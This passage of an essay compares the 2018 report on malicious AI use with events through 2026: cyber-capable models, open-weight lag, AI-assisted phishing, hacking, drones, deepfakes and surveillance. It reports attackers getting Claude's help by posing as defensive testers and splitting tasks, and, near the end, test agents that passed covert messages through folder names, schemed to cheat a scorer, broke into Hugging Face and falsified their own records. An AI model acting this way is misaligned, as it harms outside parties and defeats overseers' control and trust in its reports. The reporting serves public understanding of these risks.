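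Anthropic publishes some of this work. In July it released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that Mythos Preview helped to find, one on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and one on a weakened form of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography. The companies seem to keep an attack secret when people already depend on what it would break, which is sensible.

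The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, wrote *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement. She supports careful disclosure where systems in use are at risk and people need time to protect them, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

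The joint statement cites her in support of continuing the research. It is harder to reconcile with her other argument, that cryptography owes its strength to open inquiry and independent review. Outside cryptographers cannot review a method they have not seen, and the companies gave no date for publishing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had made the same complaint about GPT-2. This time, though, the US government has received the findings and acted on them, so the public does not have to rely entirely on the companies' word.

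### How much time withholding buys

If a company withholds a model, it delays misuse only until someone publishes the weights of an equivalent one. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He took an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

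By this method, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In hacking specifically, tests put leading open-weight models about four to seven months behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability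 comparable to that of a closed model released four months before it.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Shevlane also estimated a delay of four to seven months for GPT-2. Training a leading model now costs far more than the $50,000 it cost in 2019, yet withholding one still delays others' access to a comparable model by about as long. Two master's students could copy GPT-2, but a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a well-funded company, so the length of the delay now depends on whether a handful of such companies keep publishing their weights.

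These figures count from the day the closed model became publicly available. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a period of restricted access adds to the total lag. AISI warned that the lag it measured might not hold for the unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, which open-weight developers could take longer to match. If a lag of six to seven months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open equivalent would appear in May or June 2027, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their cryptography.

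Open-weight models may also be cheaper. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

In 2025 Helen Toner, who co-wrote the 2018 report, thought that trying to keep any given level of AI ability out of most people's hands would fail because the cost of reaching it falls so quickly. She proposed that society use the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the wide availability of that ability as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. Preparation might include better screening of synthetic DNA orders to address biological risks, and for hacking it means finding and repairing software flaws.

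Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws can be used to estimate how much a head start helps defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new AI model can find 60 of them. If attackers and defenders get the AI model on the same day, attackers can use 60 flaws until they are repaired. If defenders get it six months earlier and repair the 60 they find, attackers who later find 60 of the original 100 at random can use, on average, only 24 of them (60 × 40 / 100).

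That argument for Project Glasswing is strong for software that updates itself, but weaker for organisations that are slow to install repairs. A hospital that runs old equipment, for example, may need more time than any laboratory can give it. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

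The short interval is also a problem for advocates of open models. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities that October, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had long argued for them, publicly asked whether he had misjudged the danger (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

### Later verdicts on GPT-2

The people who made the GPT-2 decision have drawn different lessons from it. In his 2024 retrospective, Jack Clark admitted that he had been wrong about timing and wrote that he had grown warier of policies built around one confident prediction. He preferred a few ideas that would be useful in almost any future. He also warned that proposals based on extreme risks tend to give a regulator a lot of power, and that governments rarely give power back. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, was still tying its releases to predictions of extreme risk, although it also tested its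 models to check those predictions.

In March 2025, OpenAI distanced itself from its decision to release GPT-2 in stages. In an account of its thinking on safety, it attributed the decision to a belief that very advanced AI would arrive in one sudden jump, so a laboratory should treat present systems with much more caution than they seemed to deserve. OpenAI said it now expected a series of gradually more useful systems instead, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

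Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, objected publicly. He said the GPT-2 release had not depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step, which he said was the same gradual approach the company was now praising. He accepted that a full release in February 2019 would probably have been fine, but said the people deciding could not have known that. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

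The public record mostly supports Brundage. In 2019 he told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI's version is also partly true. "Cameron" described the decision as partly symbolic, a rehearsal for stronger models, and a rehearsal involves more caution than the current model requires. But expecting stronger models later doesn't mean expecting them to arrive suddenly.

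The staged release of GPT-2 was practice for a situation that did arise. Seven years later, Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, whose release could plausibly have done serious damage, and three of the company's leaders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had signed the GPT-2 announcement. But OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 looks worse by comparison, because Anthropic immediately gave its model to people who could use it for defence and published evidence that others could check, neither of which OpenAI had done in February 2019.

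The old suspicion about publicity also returned. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for possibly record-breaking stock market listings while trying to assure governments that their models were safe. Such a company gains from having a model that sounds too powerful to sell. Ho (2026) collected the public evidence for Epoch AI in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* In April, doubters could fairly point out that the first network Mythos Preview beat at AISI was weakly defended. Its lead was also short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that the institute took this to mean the gains were not limited to one family of models. This counts against the idea that Anthropic alone could contain the ability, but it is also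 a reason to believe the ability was real.

In 2019 some researchers feared that a false alarm over GPT-2 would make people ignore a later, justified one. That does not seem to have happened. The models of April 2026 prompted official warnings in several countries, and more than 100 companies signed the letter in August. Security engineers could read the bug reports themselves and did not have to rely on a laboratory's claims about the danger.

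## The report's forecasts compared with what happened

Brundage and colleagues looked only five years ahead, so the period for most of their forecasts ended in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table compares the forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2023 and by December 2026.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence presents its scenarios as illustrations, and its authors expected that some would never happen. It would be unfair to count a scenario, such as a cleaning robot killing a finance minister with a bomb, as a failed forecast because it has not occurred. The report's general claims should be judged more strictly, but they are hard to refute because they apply only if nobody develops adequate defences. If an attack never came, the authors could say that the defences had worked. A claim should therefore count as correct only if there is evidence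 that the attack happened and that AI made a difference to it.

| Forecast | Evidence | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, personal phishing would become cheap | People click on a language model's messages about as often as on an expert's | Partly right | Right about the ability, with little evidence about losses |
| More people could carry out skilled hacking | Criminals and spies have let AI do much of the work | Too early | Right |
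| Attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Attackers break into AI products, mostly through ordinary software flaws | Mostly experiments | Partly right |
| Attackers would be harder to trace | AI companies have caught some attackers from their own records | Unproven | Partly wrong |
| Small groups could attack from a distance with robots | Cheap drones spread quickly, but people flew most of them | Right about drones, too early about autonomy | Autonomy is growing, mainly in armies |
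| Forged voices and video would deceive people | Criminals have used both to steal money | Right | Right |
| Automated propaganda would sway the public | Many fakes, but little measured effect on elections | Unproven | Unproven |
| AI would make surveillance cheaper for authoritarian states | China uses it to pick out people for detention | Right, but already true in 2018 | Right |

### Phishing

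Two experiments tested the report's main example, one before the 2023 deadline and one after it. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) used a program that also researched each participant online before writing the email. It found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

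| Type of email | Clicked in the 2023 experiment | Clicked in the 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Language model alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Language model with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The two experiments used different emails and participants, so figures can be reliably compared only within a column. In 2023 the model's emails did better than ordinary phishing but clearly worse than the experts' emails. In 2024 they did about as well as the experts'. The 2024 experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The model's emails may therefore have been noticeably better or worse than the experts', but chance is unlikely to explain their lead over ordinary phishing.

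This is good evidence that, with AI, attackers no longer have to choose between sending a few careful messages and many careless ones. It is weaker evidence of harm, since a criminal still has to turn a click into money. AI also helped defenders in the same study, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of the phishing emails and raised few false alarms. The researchers still concluded that language models help attackers far more than defenders. One of them, Bruce Schneier, had suggested in 2018 that defenders might gain more.

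### Break-ins with AI doing the work

At the end of 2023 there was still little sign of the automated hacking that the report had predicted. When OpenAI and Microsoft closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups in February 2024, they found that the groups had mostly used language models to translate documents, look things up and correct code, tasks they could have done with a search engine and help from a competent colleague.

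In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The spies told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some passwords that Claude reported obtaining did not work.

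Amazon reported a cruder case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The criminal relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a network was well defended.

AI let one person do a team's work in extortion and spying, both of which existed long before Claude. This is what Brundage and colleagues meant by expanding existing threats. The Amazon case also fits their expectation that poorly defended organisations would suffer most, since stronger passwords and a second login step would have stopped much of it.

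These cases count against another forecast, that AI would make attackers harder to trace. Anthropic could reconstruct the spying campaign because the spies sent their instructions through its computers. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such record, so companies' reports probably overrepresent attackers who use hosted models.

The forecast about attacks on AI systems has come only partly true. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Intruders used ordinary software flaws to break into one of these products, LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and then stole login details and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Such break-ins have more to do with companies hurriedly connecting insecure software to valuable accounts than with the altered stop signs that the 2018 report described.

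### A flood of software flaws

By 2026 AI was doing much of the searching for software flaws, work that had once needed skilled people. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the growth to AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of it to GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their catalogues and adding old records.

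Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, found 495 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared between January and June. That is about 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, down from 2.7% in late 2023, and KIberblick gives the same figure in November. Researchers had credited AI with finding 1,061 flaws, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, so attackers seem no more likely to use a flaw found by AI than any other.

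The number of attacks rose even though the percentage held steady, because 1.4% of a larger total is a larger number. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) also reports growth in a count by Cisco's security researchers, and *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports growth in Google's count. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

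| Source | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Hinton | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Greig | January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | Monthly average 67% above 2025 |

The three organisations keep different lists, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But all three found that exploitation rose, and two clearly found that it rose more slowly than discovery. Attacks can come months or years after publication, so the figures for 2026 will grow.

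AI's contribution to the attacks is harder to determine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovering and exploiting flaws. The group's researchers thought attackers might be using language models mainly to study software fixes. A fix shows which part of a program was faulty, so an attacker can work backwards to the flaw and target anyone who has not yet installed the fix. In early 2026 an AI agent (a model that uses software tools and acts on its own) found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more had joined within a week.

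Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit published flaws vary widely. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack had fallen from 120 days to 80, although the number of flaws attacked within a month had stayed at about 200. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an estimate from the security firm Recorded Future that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. These firms cannot be measuring the same thing, but both found that attackers had become faster.

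Many defenders have become slower to patch their software. The median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's (2026) summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The groups that attacked BeyondTrust's customers needed less than a quarter of those 43 days to begin their attacks. Defenders with skilled staff did much better. Mozilla's engineers, for example, used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single version of Firefox.

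So far 2026 resembles the first half of the WannaLaugh scenario, in which better tools make large companies safer before criminals use them to attack everyone else. Emergency measures in the scenario also ruin millions of devices, and hurried repairs seem to have caused damage in 2026 too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages within one week at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency.

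The report also claimed that people would be much harder to protect than computers. In the Verizon study, exploited software flaws were the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches. A count of break-ins leaves out frauds that don't need one, so it can't show whether the claim was right, but computers have not proved easy to protect.

### Drones with and without autonomy

The forecast that cheap robots would give small groups precise weapons came true almost at once. In August 2018, two commercial drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas. Mexican drug cartels and rebels in Myanmar later dropped bombs from similar drones. Falling prices for motors, cameras and batteries explain most of this. People flew the drones, which relied little on recent progress in AI.

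The best evidence about autonomy comes from Ukraine. Both armies there have used huge numbers of small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. Pilots steer them by watching video from the drone's camera, but jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before the drone reaches its target. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to the target and steers the drone the rest of the way without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If that is roughly right, AI now significantly increases the damage each drone can do. But most drones still lacked such software, and it became useful only after the report's deadline.

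In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them to the edges of air bases deep inside Russia and used them to destroy bombers. Pilots steered the drones from far away over the mobile phone network, and Ukraine's security service said software could take over if the signal failed. The attack combined distance, cheap hardware and surprise, much as Brundage and colleagues had feared. But a state intelligence service spent about 18 months preparing it, so it does not show that a handful of terrorists could do the same.

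The evidence for autonomous attacks before 2023 is weak. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

Defence has developed unevenly, as the report predicted. It suggested using drones to catch other drones, but said they might be too expensive. By 2025 Ukraine was bringing down Russian attack drones with interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars, well below the price of their targets. This works for an army with radar and trained crews, but a football crowd has neither. In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day. The police never found anyone responsible, so an attacker may not need AI to stay anonymous.

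### Forgery and persuasion

One possibility in the 2018 report was a chatbot that could eventually pass for another person in a video chat. Criminals achieved much the same result by early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. AI was essential to this fraud because the employee had been suspicious of the initial email, and seeing familiar faces removed the doubt. A call to the officer's usual number would have exposed the fraud.

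Forgery has been less effective in politics. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had paid $150 for the recording. Biden won easily. American regulators banned such calls within weeks and later fined the consultant $6 million.

It is unclear whether a fake recording changed the outcome of Slovakia's election in September 2023. The recording circulated two days before the vote, and in it Michal Šimečka, a party leader, seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost, and many commentators blamed the recording. But the winning party had been ahead in most polls, and nobody has shown that enough voters changed their minds.

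Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate a speech. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Malik had said much the same about fake news in 2018, and evidence from elections since then mostly supports his view.

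But AI has increased the amount of propaganda. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website linked to Russian disinformation that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more stories on a wider range of subjects, and readers found its articles as persuasive as before. This is one of the few studies to compare the same propagandist's work before and after adopting AI, but it does not measure whether the extra stories changed any votes.

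Experiments suggest that conversations persuade people more than articles do. In 2019, GPT-2's articles hardly changed anyone's views. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had people discuss the candidates with a chatbot. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of about ten points. But these participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do.

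Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make persuasion more effective by tailoring messages to each person, which looks doubtful. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that using personal details added little to the models' persuasiveness. Training a model to persuade and having it fill its answers with factual claims had much larger effects, although the more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

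The warning that guilty people would dismiss genuine evidence as fake has had mixed support. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could regain some support by calling a true written story misinformation. The same excuse did not work against video, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, so this result may not last.

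### Surveillance

The report was right about surveillance, but what it forecast was already happening. In the report, a computer marks a fictional character, Avinash, as a threat. Six days after OpenAI announced the report, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flagged people for investigation. Leaked documents later revealed that in one week of June 2017, before the report was finished, the system had flagged 24,412 people in part of the region. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps.

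China's government would have repressed people in Xinjiang without AI, and it also relied on many police officers. But there is some evidence that the technology itself matters. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Defence has still made the least progress against surveillance by governments.

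### Subjects the report missed

Brundage and colleagues wrote about biology mainly as a field with useful rules for dangerous research. None of their scenarios involves AI helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They mentioned attacks on facilities that hold such weapons, but judged those attacks the least likely.

AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons became a plausible danger within the report's five-year horizon. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program for designing medicines and reversed its goal so that it looked for toxic molecules. In under six hours it suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be deadlier. Making a weapon takes much more than designing a molecule, and in 2024 a RAND Corporation experiment found that language models did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack. No such attack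 with AI help is publicly known. Omitting this danger therefore did not make the report's forecasts false, but the report left out the harm that most clearly shaped later safety rules, including the precautions Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4.

The report's treatment of sexual deepfakes was a worse failure, because the harm was already happening. The report gives them one paragraph, which says people were putting faces into "adult videos" and treats this as an early sign that the public could no longer trust recordings. It does not discuss the women in the videos. Yet the company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online in 2019 and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent.

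The tools then became much easier to use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make about three million sexualised images over eleven days around New Year 2026. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. AI clearly made harm on this scale possible, since few people have the skill to forge such pictures by hand.

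One could have predicted this from the report's own argument that easier attacks reach people whom nobody would previously have bothered to target. But the report focused on political consequences, so it examined how deepfakes might affect elections and trials.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

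Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and noticed that they all shared a store of software packages. They could communicate by creating folders there and writing messages in the folders' names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

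Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted a correct one for any task. They did not trust this shortcut because they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

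The agents began with login details that other people had carelessly left online. On 11 July one agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's computers reveal confidential information, and hundreds of others switched to the same method. By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's dataset servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

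This falls outside the 2018 report, which covers only harm that a person or organisation intends, and OpenAI intended none. In Shah and colleagues' terms, it was misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and beyond their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group to cheat. Their behaviour is closer to that of the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which hides the mess, than to any scenario in the 2018 report.

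Most defences against misuse, such as reviewing customers, closing their accounts or keeping a model's weights private, were irrelevant because the model that led this attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. Closer attention to earlier warnings might have helped. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity from the same test, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI removed some of the agents' access, and it resumed testing two days later.

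Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate, agreed the questions with them and could remove confidential details from their report. They had to use AI to read most of the records, and they found that at least 7% of the agents in their sample had falsified part of their own record. The main facts are still well supported, because the investigators had the messages themselves and OpenAI gave the same account of them. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

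Other companies had this problem too. Defense One (2026) refers to breakouts in July involving Anthropic and OpenAI. The Record, a security news site, reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone can prevent further cases.

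The break-in may also lead to deliberate misuse. OpenAI warned that attackers might copy the method and send out groups of agents that share discoveries and divide up the work. A criminal could give these agents a way to communicate, which the agents at OpenAI had to invent for themselves while their makers tried to keep them apart.
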